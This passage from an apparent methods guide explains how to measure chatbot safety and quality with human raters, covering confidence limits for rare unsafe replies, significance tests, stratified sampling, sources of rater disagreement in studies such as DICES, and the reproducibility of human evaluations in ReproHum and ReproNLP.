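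The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/N. With 1,000 conversations and no unsafe ones, the limit is 0.3%. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 requires 30,000 conversations with no unsafe ones. For a chatbot that holds a million conversations a day, a limit of 3% would allow up to 30,000 unsafe ones daily.

The rule of three assumes that the conversations are a random sample of the ones the team wants to draw conclusions about, and that the raters recognise every unsafe conversation. If they catch only half of the unsafe conversations, the upper limit for 100 conversations is about 6% instead of 3%. Having more raters read the same 100 conversations can help catch more of the unsafe ones, but it cannot bring the limit below 3%.

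Finding a few unsafe conversations doesn't make the rate much more certain. If raters flag one of 100 conversations as unsafe, the 95% confidence interval for the unsafe rate runs from almost zero to 5.4%. If they flag three, it runs from 0.6% to 8.5%.

### Is one chatbot safer than the other?

Suppose five of A's 100 conversations are unsafe and none of B's are. If the two sets of conversations came from different scenarios, the team could use Fisher's exact test. This test assumes that the chatbots are equally safe and asks how often all five unsafe conversations would come from the same chatbot by chance. The probability that all five come from A is

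(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) = 0.03.

The probability for B is the same, so the p-value is 0.06, and a result of five against none is not significant at the 5% level. Six against none gives a p-value of 0.03, which is significant.

In the two-chatbot study, both chatbots face the same scenarios, so McNemar's test is the right choice. It counts only the scenarios in which exactly one chatbot is unsafe and treats each as a fair coin toss, as the sign test does. If there are five such scenarios and the same chatbot is unsafe in all of them, the p-value is 2 × (½)⁵, or about 0.06. With six, it is again about 0.03.

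The two tests can give different results when both chatbots fail in the same scenario. Suppose A is unsafe in eight scenarios and B in three, and two of these are scenarios where both are unsafe. McNemar's test leaves out those two because they don't help to separate the chatbots. It compares the six scenarios where only A is unsafe with the one where only B is, which gives a p-value of 0.13.

Either test needs one decision per conversation, because three raters' flags on the same conversation are not three independent results.

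The number of conversations needed rises steeply as harms become rarer. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power and separate sets of conversations, the approximate number per chatbot is

N = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true unsafe rates and 7.85 is the square of the factor 2.8 from the power calculation for average scores.

| Unsafe rates to tell apart | Conversations per chatbot |
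|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |

One chatbot is unsafe twice as often as the other in every row, but the last comparison needs more than a hundred times as many conversations as the first. To compare rates of 1% and 2%, the team would have to rate 4,600 conversations, which would take 690 hours if three raters each spent three minutes on every conversation.

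### Provoking unsafe replies

It would take less work to write scenarios in which unsafe replies are more likely. The team could replace the scenarios about broken boilers with more requests about doses, self-harm or dangerous chemicals. When test users are friendly, raters can end up almost never using a safety label, as happened with the antisocial label in ABC-Eval. If the new scenarios raised the two chatbots' unsafe rates to 15% and 30%, about 120 conversations per chatbot would be enough to tell them apart.

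With provocative scenarios, however, the team no longer learns how often ordinary users meet a danger. A chatbot that fails in 30% of these scenarios may fail in 1% of everyday conversations or in one in 100,000, depending on how many users behave like those in the scenarios. The ranking of two chatbots might also change, because one could be better at refusing obvious requests for harmful information while the other makes fewer dangerous mistakes when answering ordinary medical questions.

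The delusions study used a script to provoke the models, which exposed large differences between them that single harmless questions would not have shown. Some models recognised the problem within a week, while four never did. But each model had only one conversation, and the fictional user sent the next scripted message whatever the model had replied. Sterna and colleagues therefore say that their results describe how these conversations went, not how the models behave in general.

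Provocative scenarios work well for finding failures and comparing how chatbots handle a defined danger. A team that uses them should report its result as, for instance, "unsafe in 12 of 40 scenarios about overdoses", not as an overall unsafe rate.

### Oversampling suspicious conversations

If the team has records of real use, it can use stratified sampling to estimate the overall rate without reading thousands of harmless conversations. A filter, such as a keyword search or an AI judge, picks out suspicious conversations. Raters then read all or most of these and a random sample of the rest.

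Online platforms face a similar problem, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires them to report the "accuracy" of their automated content moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) argue in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that ordinary accuracy is unsuitable when violations are rare. If 2 in 1,000 posts contain hate speech, a filter that approves everything is 99.8% accurate. They recommend reporting precision, the share of flagged posts that are real violations, and recall, the share of all violations that the filter flags. Estimating recall from a random sample can be extremely expensive, but stratified sampling with trained classifiers was much more efficient in their simulations.

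Suppose a company has 10,000 logged conversations, and its filter marks 200 as suspicious. Raters read all 200 and a random 500 of the rest:

| Group | Conversations | Rated | Found unsafe | Estimated unsafe in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 200 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Rest | 9,800 | 500 | 1 | 19.6 |
| Total | 10,000 | 700 | 51 | 69.6 |

The raw rate of 51/700, or 7.3%, is far too high because the raters saw a disproportionate number of suspicious conversations. To correct for this, the team weights each of the 500 rated conversations from the other 9,800 as 9,800/500 = 19.6 conversations. Only one of those 500 was unsafe, so it counts as 19.6. Adding the 50 unsafe conversations from the suspicious group gives an estimated rate of 69.6/10,000, or 0.7%.

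The standard error of this estimate is about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for a simple random sample of 700. The gain is modest because most of the uncertainty comes from a single conversation, the only unsafe one among the 500 sampled from those the filter did not flag. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.1% among unflagged conversations, so the overall rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.6%. The filter's precision is 50/200, or 25%. Its estimated recall is 50/69.6, or 72%, but it could be as low as 31% or as high as 99%.

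A better filter would miss fewer unsafe conversations and make the estimate more precise. However good the filter seems, the team still has to sample the conversations it passes, because the ones it marks as suspicious can't show what it misses. The team should mix the two groups and hide the filter's labels so that raters don't expect one group to be unsafe and the other safe.

Raters will usually have a higher kappa on the 700 conversations than on a random sample, because unsafe conversations are more common among the 700. The team should say which set its kappa comes from.

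Reweighting also multiplies the raters' mistakes. If they wrongly flag 1% of safe conversations, the 500 sampled from outside the suspicious group will contain about five false flags. These count as 98 unsafe conversations and raise the estimated rate from 0.7% to 1.7%. If an adjudicator can review only a few conversations, the team should start with the flagged ones from outside the suspicious group, since each counts almost 20 times as much as one from inside it.

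## When raters disagree about safety, is it error or a difference of judgment?

Suppose two raters in the two-chatbot study pass the headache conversation and the third flags it. One of them may have made a mistake, such as skimming the reply, misreading the question or not knowing how much of the painkiller is dangerous. A better rubric and more training would reduce such errors. Or the raters may know the same facts but have different standards, for example about how strongly a chatbot should warn an adult. Training could still make their answers match, but only by replacing one person's standard with another's. A majority vote is a reasonable way to remove errors, but it hides differences in standards.

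### How to tell them apart

The most direct test is to have the same people rate the same conversations again after a few weeks. If they change 10% of their answers, two raters with identical standards would also disagree on about 10% through inconsistency alone. Differing standards would then explain little of a 12% disagreement between raters. If people change only 2% of their own answers, most of that 12% comes from stable differences between raters.

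A stable difference can still be a mistake, for instance when raters understand the question differently, as the students in the delusions study apparently did. The team therefore also needs the raters' reasons, and after the scoring it can show each rater what the others wrote. If a rater withdraws a "safe" rating after learning that the dose exceeds the daily limit, that rating was an error. A rater who already knew the limit and still finds the chatbot's warning sufficient has a different standard. The team should keep the original answers, since some people give in to a confident colleague.

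If standards depend on background, people with a similar background should also agree more with each other than with outsiders. Testing this takes many more than three raters.

### DICES: a hundred opinions on each conversation

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, published two sets of chatbot conversations to study disagreement about safety. The more balanced set has 350 conversations of up to five turns, in which people tried to provoke an early Google chatbot into an unsafe answer. For each conversation, 123 people in the US answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A rater's overall verdict was "unsafe" if they answered yes to any question. The team removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering implausibly fast or giving the same answer throughout. The other 104 gave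 36,400 verdicts, about 60% safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

Raters flagged many conversations as unsafe, but their agreement was low. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.19 among the men, 0.16 among the women and 0.18 between men and women, so the overall value must be about 0.17. The scoring rule probably lowered it, because a single yes to any of the 16 questions made a conversation count as unsafe. If a careful rater wrongly answers yes to each question 1% of the time, independently, that rater will mark about 15% of harmless conversations as unsafe.

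Alpha differed more when the researchers combined race and gender:

| Group | Raters | Alpha within the group | Alpha with everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 9 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| White men | 9 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Prabhakaran and colleagues checked these values with a permutation test that shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters. All five groups had at least one significant result, but only two results remained significant after correction for multiple tests: the high agreement of Latine women with everyone else, and the ratio of white men's agreement with each other to their agreement with outsiders. The evidence for even these two is weaker than it looks, because the test counted extreme values only on the side where each result fell. If the groups did not differ,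 about 10% of such tests would still give a p-value below 0.05.

Alpha was at most 0.24 in any of these groups, so people of the same race and gender still disagreed a great deal. Background explains some of the disagreement in DICES, but it poorly predicts what any one person will flag. Latine raters had the highest alpha of any racial group, but Aroyo and colleagues found that white raters agreed most when agreement was measured as the share of raters who chose the most popular answer.

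A second reanalysis, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), included the larger DICES set. It fitted ordinal mixed-effects models to verdicts by 252 raters in the US and India on 1,340 conversations. Neither race nor gender alone made a clear difference, but some combinations did. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than white men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were less likely than white raters to call one safe. The paper also reports a strong effect of age but is inconsistent about its direction. According to the text, older raters gave fewer "safe" verdicts, but according to a caption, they gave fewer "unsafe" ones. In the 350 conversations alone, Prabhakaran and colleagues found no significant effect of age. The largest differences were between rounds of data collection, which used different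 conversations, raters and numbers of questions.

#### A case with a plausible explanation

In one DICES conversation, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that Black raters were more sensitive to the reference because of the history of racist violence in the US.

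That is plausible, but the researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, and among 350 conversations a few gaps of this size could arise by chance. Even if the gap is real, some raters may have missed the allusion, while others may have understood it and found the reply harmless. Only the first group would have made an error, and the verdicts alone don't show which raters were in it.

Google's own safety experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of the conversations, and the reason is again uncertain. In 30% the experts saw a danger and the majority did not, while the reverse happened in 4%. The experts may have noticed subtle dangers that most people miss, or they may have applied a stricter company policy. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating raters' sincere beliefs from rater error and poor task design needs more work.

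### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The strongest recent claim that safety disagreements are differences of judgment comes from Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three psychiatrists rated 360 single replies to invented messages about mental health, from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. After a 90-minute calibration session, each scored every reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight dimensions. The single-rater ICC for absolute agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. These are five of the eight dimensions:

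| Dimension | ICC, one rater | Alpha | Average, rater A | Average, rater B | Average, rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | −0.20 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | −0.01 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.00 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | −0.02 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.21 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

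Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. They measured disagreement by the average distance of the three ratings from their mean, which would be 0.44 if two raters gave a 4 and the third gave a 3. The average distance was 0.60 for replies that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for attention deficit disorder. However, disagreement was slightly higher for replies that might reinforce hallucinations than for those about suicide (0.602 against 0.598). Disagreement was considerable in all ten categories. The difference between suicide and attention deficit disorder was statistically significant, but that compares only two of the categories, with about 36 replies each.

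In interviews after the rating, the psychiatrists described different priorities. A looked first for anything that could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the reply would lead a person to seek help, since a safe but cold answer might end the conversation. C emphasised cultural context and gave a high score for boundaries only if the chatbot stated that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied with the boundaries if the chatbot did not claim to provide therapy and suggested professional help.

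The interviews explain the scores for boundaries well. C gave a 2 to 92% of the replies, as one would expect if few contained the reminder. But the rubric allowed both readings. It defined a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans" and a 4 as a clear statement of the chatbot's role plus a referral where needed. A reply that recommends a doctor without overstepping or including a disclaimer fits neither description. Separate questions about the disclaimer, the overstepping and the referral might have produced near-perfect agreement on what the replies contained. The psychiatrists could still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters, which would be a real difference of judgment.

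In Jafari and colleagues' rubric, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm, so C's high scores mean that, of the three raters, C considered the replies least harmful. Jafari and colleagues interpret the scores the opposite way, as showing that C saw the most potential harm, which would fit C's strictness elsewhere. But C was strict about disclaimers and empathy and lenient about harm, which is harder to explain by a single outlook.

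The researchers acknowledge that no rater rated the same reply twice, so the study cannot show how much of the disagreement came from individual raters being inconsistent. The evidence that raters applied different standards is good for boundaries but weaker for the other dimensions.

### What the negative alpha means

Jafari and colleagues interpret the alpha of −0.20 for boundaries as structured disagreement, in which the others scored low when one rater scored high. If that meant opposite rankings, the psychiatrists would disagree about which replies were better. A difference in strictness is enough to produce a negative alpha, as a small example shows:

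| Reply | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

All three raters rank the replies identically. The average squared difference between two ratings of the same reply is (0 + 4 + 4)/3 = 2.67, and between two ratings from anywhere in the table it is 2.35, so alpha is 1 − 2.67/2.35 = −0.14. Alpha is negative because it treats the raters as interchangeable. Two ratings of the same reply always come from different people, often including the strict rater, while some pairs from the whole table come from the same person and so differ less. The absolute-agreement ICC for these scores is 0.16, and the consistency ICC is 1.00.

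The psychiatrists' scores for boundaries have the same pattern, with a slightly positive ICC, a negative alpha and one much stricter rater. A positive ICC means that, on average, the raters' scores rose and fell together at least slightly from one reply to another. If the team calculated alpha from squared differences, the published ICC, alpha and averages imply a consistency ICC of roughly 0.3. The psychiatrists would then have agreed weakly about which replies were better but disagreed strongly about how good they were.

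The study also found that when A gave a 4 for boundaries, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases, but this doesn't show that their judgments were opposed. C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies, so the figure would have been about 92% even if their scores had been unrelated.

### Two studies with higher agreement

Clinicians can agree much better than this on a similar subject. In the suicide-risk study by Bentley and colleagues, which validated a safety test called VERA-MH, alpha was 0.77 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.82). All three clinicians chose the same category in 75% of the 450 combinations of conversation and dimension. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common combination was "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm". One harmful feature was enough for the worst category, so a disagreement about a single point could produce opposite verdicts.

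In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock and colleagues had ten clinicians review 30 simulated conversations with teenagers. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and their agreement had an alpha of 0.55. They decided whether each of 22 criteria applied and, if so, whether the chatbot had met, partly met or missed it. They chose "does not apply" for most of the 658 combinations of conversation and criterion, so the alpha mainly reflects agreement about when a criterion was relevant. In 46 combinations, all three clinicians gave different answers. The ratings came from the two calibration rounds, so they do not measure how well the clinicians agreed after calibration.

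Mock and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to differences in values and clinical training, citing the study of the psychiatrists. One dispute was whether a chatbot should actively ask about risks or avoid introducing worries the teenager had not raised, and that does sound like a difference of judgment. But the clinicians also found "partly met" hard to apply, which is a problem with the rubric.

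### Why agreement differed so much

The four studies differ in many ways at once:

| Study | Material | Raters per item | Questions | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroyo and colleagues | Last reply of a short conversation | 104 lay people | 16 safety questions, any yes counts | About 0.17 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Single replies | 3 psychiatrists | Eight five-point scales | 0.15 |
| Mock and colleagues | Whole conversations | 3 of 10 clinicians | 22 criteria | 0.55 |
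| Bentley and colleagues | Whole conversations | 3 of 6 clinicians | 30 specific items, converted into five ratings | 0.77 |

The table gives the psychiatrists' alpha for all eight dimensions together because the figure from Bentley and colleagues also pools dimensions. Pooling can raise alpha because a pattern shared by all raters, such as scoring empathy lower than relevance, counts as agreement. Seven of the psychiatrists' eight separate alphas were below their pooled 0.15. Comparing the pooled 0.77 with a single-dimension alpha of −0.20 would therefore exaggerate the contrast.

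The form of the rubric is probably the most important cause. The clinicians in the suicide-risk study checked for specific events, such as whether the chatbot asked a direct question about suicidal thoughts, while the psychiatrists had to judge matters of degree, such as how much warmth a reply conveyed. But a checklist leaves part of the judgment to the people who write it, so the clinicians could agree that the chatbot had asked the question and still disagree about whether it should have.

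The same raters also get a lower alpha or ICC when the replies are similar in quality. The psychiatrists' average harm scores ranged from 3.9 to 4.8 out of 5, so they had few clearly harmful replies to tell apart from the rest. In the suicide-risk study, by contrast, 31% of ratings were "Best Practice", 34% "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm" and 24% "High Potential for Harm".

Calibration probably helped, but the amount of it does not explain the gap by itself, since the psychiatrists had also practised and discussed examples. Bentley and colleagues gave their clinicians feedback after every 30 conversations, but alpha was already 0.81 for the first 30. However, all six clinicians worked for the same company and may already have shared its rules for handling suicide risk.

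Someone rating a single reply has to imagine the person who receives it, and one psychiatrist pointed out that different raters may imagine different people. Raters who read a whole conversation can see how the user reacts. This difference could contribute to the gap, but the clinicians in *SAFE-Teen* read whole conversations and still disagreed often.

The number of raters does not systematically raise or lower alpha, but each rater has more influence on it when there are fewer of them. An unusually strict person is in two of the three pairs when there are three raters, but in only about 2% of the pairs when there are 104. The psychiatrists' results therefore depend heavily on C, and another three psychiatrists might agree considerably more or less.

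No study in this comparison varied one of these factors while holding the others constant. A useful experiment would have the same clinicians rate the same replies with both kinds of rubric, then rate some of the replies again a month later.

### Keeping disagreement in the result

The simplest step is to publish every rater's answers, as DICES does, so that others can test different ways of combining them. But individual ratings don't determine whether a chatbot is safe enough to release, and detailed rater profiles can identify people in small groups. Homan and colleagues merged several small ethnic categories to protect their raters' anonymity.

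A team can also report the distribution of verdicts for each conversation. "61 unsafe, 35 safe and 8 unsure" is more informative than "unsafe by majority". But if 10% of raters flag a conversation, the distribution doesn't show whether they were careless or were the only ones who saw the problem.

Some teams may want to go further and use the verdict of the strictest group, so that a majority cannot outvote the people most affected by a harm. But which group is strictest depends partly on chance. Suppose 12 groups of nine raters have identical standards, and each rater has a one-in-three chance of flagging a conversation. On average, about 60% of the raters in the strictest group will flag it. A team that uses this rule needs large groups, and should choose the group in advance for a reason connected with the harm. Otherwise it may reject harmless replies because of random variation.

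A mixed-effects model can include terms for both group differences and individual raters' strictness. But subtracting C's strictness treats it as a personal quirk, even though C may have been the only psychiatrist to enforce the disclaimer in the rubric. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to declare their clinical approach before they rate, so that each score can be linked to an approach. With only one expert per approach, nobody could separate the effect of the approach from that of the individual expert.

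The last option is to set the standard by policy. A company or regulator could require every chatbot to state that it is an AI when someone asks for help with a mental health problem. Raters would then only check whether it did so, and they would agree more often. Jafari and colleagues object to settling such disputes through discussion or an adjudicator, because this may force an expert to abandon a defensible view and create a false consensus. A policy has the same drawback, and whoever writes it can choose a standard that suits their own product. But a policy at least makes the choice visible, whereas averaging A's 4 and C's 2 gives a 3 that neither psychiatrist would defend.

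In the two-chatbot study, the team could write a rule for known dangers, such as replies that approve a dose above the recommended maximum. It would treat disagreements about whether a reply broke the rule as errors and have a pharmacist resolve them. For everything else, it would keep the broad question "is anything here unsafe?" and publish the split votes with the raters' reasons.

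## Do the results hold when a study is repeated?

Suppose another team wants to check A's lead in coherence. The team could repeat the study as exactly as possible, with the same 200 conversations, the same rubric and three new raters with the same qualifications. Or it could test the conclusion with new materials, such as 100 other scenarios. If the exact repetition fails, the original lead may have depended on chance, on the particular raters or on some detail missing from the paper. If only the test with new scenarios fails, A's lead may be real but limited to the original ones. A successful repetition doesn't prove the conclusion, because new raters who also reward long answers would repeat the original mistake.

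In *QRA++*, Belz (2025) uses two terms from the science of measurement. Repeatability is how closely results match when all conditions stay the same, and reproducibility is how closely they match when some conditions change. Belz asks researchers to list each study's conditions, such as the type of raters and the exact question, because the more similar two studies are, the closer their results should be.

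### How to measure closeness

*Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) distinguishes between reproducing a value, a finding and a conclusion. In the two-chatbot study, the value could be A's average of 3.9, the finding could be that A scored higher than B, and the conclusion could be that A is the more coherent chatbot.

For values, Belz uses a version of the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the scores divided by their average:

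CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / m,

where n is the number of studies, m is the average of their scores, and s* is their standard deviation with a correction for small samples. For two studies, CV* is almost exactly the difference between the scores as a percentage of their average. Scores count from the bottom of the scale, so 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 2.9.

Suppose systems A and B score 3.9 and 3.7 in the first study, and 3.4 and 3.2 in the second because the new raters are stricter. CV* is 19 for A and 20 for B, although A's lead is the same both times. If the scores were instead 3.75 and 3.70 at first and then 3.70 and 3.75, CV* would be below 2 for both systems, but B would have overtaken A. Researchers therefore also calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores and the share of pairs of systems that stay in the same order. That share would be about half if the two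 rankings were unrelated.

CV* is a poor measure for rare safety flags. If two studies of 100 conversations each find unsafe rates of 1% and 3%, the CV* is 100, even though the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Few published studies can be repeated

In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) describe how they looked for studies to repeat in ReproHum, a project with partner laboratories in several countries. They found 177 papers that looked suitable, published from 2018 to 2022 in a leading conference and a journal on language technology. They kept 116 after removing, among others, studies that used specialists such as doctors or would cost more than about $2,000 to repeat.

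Fewer than 5% of the 116 papers gave enough public information to repeat a study exactly. The number of raters was unclear in 59 papers, and the type of rater in 37. The team wrote to every paper's authors and received answers for 45 papers (39%). Only 20 authors could provide enough material for a closer look. The most common reason authors couldn't help was that they had left a position, usually as a graduate student, and nobody had kept the files. After further rounds of questions, the team had all the details it wanted for 20 experiments in 15 papers. Only one of these experiments was about dialogue, although 22 of the 116 papers were.

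The team chose six experiments to repeat, and five turned out to have flaws. It found six kinds of problem:

- Errors in the published figures made systems look better or worse than they were.
- The number of items in the paper did not match the number in the files.
- The items were not in random order, although the researchers had meant to shuffle them.
- Raters had done very different amounts of work, although the paper reported equal shares.
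- Improvised attention checks applied to only some raters, and the work of those who failed stayed in the data.
- The researchers used the answers of a preferred rater instead of an average.

Six experiments are too few to estimate how common such errors are. These six were also among the best documented, so other studies may have more errors. The team excluded expensive studies and those with specialist raters, so its search provides little evidence about safety studies with clinicians, which are even harder to repeat.

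### ReproHum and ReproNLP

After these discoveries, ReproHum stopped trying to copy each study exactly. It standardised the experiments, corrected errors and planned to have two laboratories repeat each one. Many of the results appeared in ReproNLP, an annual exercise in which teams repeat evaluations and publish how closely their results match the originals. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) is the latest report. It adds eight repetitions of six experiments and says that the 2025 round was probably the last.

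The report also collects the results of 26 experiments from 2023 to 2025, each on one quality such as fluency. It classes reproducibility as good when CV* is up to about 10, medium when it is up to about 30 and poor when it is higher. By these limits, eight experiments had good reproducibility, 13 medium and five poor. All 26 covered texts such as summaries, paraphrases and definitions, not conversations with chatbots.

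These five examples show how much the results varied. The figures for meeting summaries come from the previous round, which Belz and Thomson (2024) describe in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*.

| Judgment | Raters | CV* | Pairs of systems in the original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two texts is closer in meaning to the input? | 120 in each repetition | 4 | 6 of 6, in both repetitions |
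| How readable is a question and its answer, from 1 to 5? | 5 | 26 | 3 of 3 |
| How well does a sentence preserve the meaning, from 0 to 100? | 6 | 30 | 6 of 15 |
| How informative is a meeting summary, from 1 to 5? | 4 | 56 | 18 of 21 in one repetition, 12 of 21 in the other |
| Does a scientific definition contain an error? | 2 | 59 | 1 of 3 |

In the readability study, the new raters gave all three systems lower scores but ranked them in the same order. In the study of meaning, the system that came first in the original with a score of 90 came last in the repetition with 46. The two repetitions of the study of meeting summaries agreed with each other on only 11 of 21 pairs, so a single repetition can be as misleading as a single original study.

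The study of definitions most resembles a safety study, because two raters answered yes or no to a question about faults. In the original study, both raters found an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions. In the repetition, both found one in 57%, 51% and 54%. At least one rater found an error in 38%, 52% and 86% of definitions in the original, and in 78% for every system in the repetition. The new raters saw no clear difference between systems that the original raters had rated very differently. With only two raters in each study, it is impossible to tell whether this comes from the task or from the habits of those four people.

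The 2025 organisers asked AI judges to rate the same definitions, and the judges ranked the systems in the same order as the original raters had. For the study of meaning, the AI ratings did not clearly support either result. Agreement with an AI judge is only weak evidence that one group of people was right, since the judge may share that group's biases.

#### What made results more stable?

Results tended to be closer when a study was repeated with more raters. Of the 14 experiments known to have had seven or more raters, 13 had a CV* below 23. In seven of the nine experiments with a CV* below 11, raters chose from at most three possible answers. The average CV* was 16 for comparisons between systems and 23 for direct ratings.

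These patterns don't establish causes, because the experiments also differed in topic, difficulty and number of items. CV* also makes comparisons look more repeatable than direct scores, since a stricter group of raters lowers every direct score but cannot make every system lose. The two worst results came from counting faults such as redundancies. This may be because counting is difficult, but CV* is also inflated when faults are rare, because it is calculated by dividing by a small average.

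### A dialogue experiment, repeated

Braggaar, Tomas and colleagues (2022), in *A reproduction study of methods for evaluating dialogue system output*, repeated Santhanam and Shaikh's comparison of four rating formats. In the original study, the six-point Likert item had looked least reliable. The reproduction used the original surveys, with the same 50 conversations rated for readability and coherence. Braggaar and colleagues recruited new crowdworkers on Prolific, all native English speakers, and collected 163 completed surveys, 40 to 42 per format. They had to retype each survey from a PDF, which took about four hours, and could not copy the layout of the ranking task exactly.

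The table gives the consistency ICC, which ignores differences in strictness:

| Format | Readability, original | Readability, repeated | Coherence, original | Coherence, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point item | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Magnitude estimation, reference fixed at 100 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Magnitude estimation, calculated reference | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
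| Best-worst scaling | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The main finding, that magnitude estimation is more reliable than a Likert item, did not hold when the study was repeated. The six-point Likert item was about as consistent as magnitude estimation for readability and was the most consistent format for coherence. On absolute agreement, where it had done worst in the original study, it scored 0.87 and 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.88 for magnitude estimation with a fixed reference.

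The difference may come from the analysis as well as the raters. Santhanam and Shaikh converted their magnitude scores, apparently into ranks, before calculating the ICC. Ranks remove differences in how strict raters are, which would explain why absolute agreement and consistency were identical for magnitude estimation in the original study. Braggaar and colleagues could not reproduce the conversion, despite several attempts to contact Santhanam and Shaikh, and used the raw scores.

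The correlation between readability and coherence scores under magnitude estimation with a fixed reference also disappeared in the repetition, falling from 0.79 to 0.06. Either the new raters were less influenced by the reference, or the original correlation also came from the conversion.

Braggaar and colleagues list eight findings, five of which held, and conclude that the results "generally replicate". That conclusion is generous, because the main finding was one of the three that did not hold. Magnitude estimation was again more consistent than best-worst scaling, and automatic measures of readability and coherence again had almost no correlation with people's ratings.

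The other three successful replications are less convincing than they look, because both studies may share an error. Raters who worked faster than average, had never evaluated a dialogue system or had never used a chatbot appeared more reliable in both. But these ICCs must describe the average of each group, since individual raters' scores correlated at most about 0.7 with the average of the others. Averaging more raters gives a more reliable score, and the groups that appeared more reliable were nearly always larger. On the six-point item for readability, the ICC was 0.88 for 32 people with no experience of evaluation and 0.74 for ten with experience. The Spearman-Brown formula converts these to about 0.19 and 0.22 for a single rater, which removes the inexperienced group's advantage.

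The two studies' average ratings of individual replies correlated at 0.61 to 0.82 for coherence and 0.39 to 0.64 for readability, depending on the format. Ji and colleagues found a much higher correlation, 0.969, when they repeated their own study, but they compared chatbots' overall averages rather than scores for single replies.

### What papers leave out

Later papers still omit much of what a second team would need to repeat a study. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025. A task is one set of instructions applied to one set of data, either to build a dataset or to evaluate a model. The papers reported the recruitment method for 90% of tasks and the number of items the raters judged for 86%. They released the guidelines for 34%, stated the raters' language proficiency for 24% and mentioned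 rater training for 19%.

Throughout the period, papers documented model evaluations less thoroughly than dataset creation. For evaluations, they more often left out how raters were recruited, paid and trained, and how the quality of ratings was controlled, even though a claim that one system beats another may depend on those ratings.

In 2022, the organisers of the main language technology conferences introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data, raters and ethics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of relevant details that the paper reported. The score had been rising since 2018, rose slightly in 2022 and then improved more slowly than before. The slowdown affected both datasets and evaluations, so the growing number of evaluations does not explain it. The checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading. According to Dhar and colleagues,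 it covers raters' instructions and pay, but neither it nor the checklist of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has a specific item on statistical power.

The audit's percentages are approximate. It covered papers with words such as "human evaluation" in the title or abstract, which probably describe their raters better than other papers do. An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then extracted the details. On 72 tasks that people had also coded, its alpha with their agreed answers was 0.61, close to the 0.59 between individual people. Human coders agreed least where they had to interpret vague descriptions, including those of recruitment and guidelines, so the percentages for these two are among the less certain. Some researchers may also have taken a step, such as training their raters, without reporting it.

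Mei and colleagues found similar gaps in their manual review. The median paper reported seven of 20 basic details, 29% of papers mentioned pay, and none used a power analysis to choose its sample size. They found guidelines in about half the papers, perhaps because they counted any description of the instructions.

### What a report should contain

A reader can judge a rating study only if the report contains at least these details:

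| Detail | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The conversations, the chatbots' exact versions and the method of producing the user's side | Nobody can rate the same material again without them, and an updated chatbot may behave differently. |
| The exact questions, anchors, instructions and screen layout | A name such as "coherence" does not show what raters judged. |
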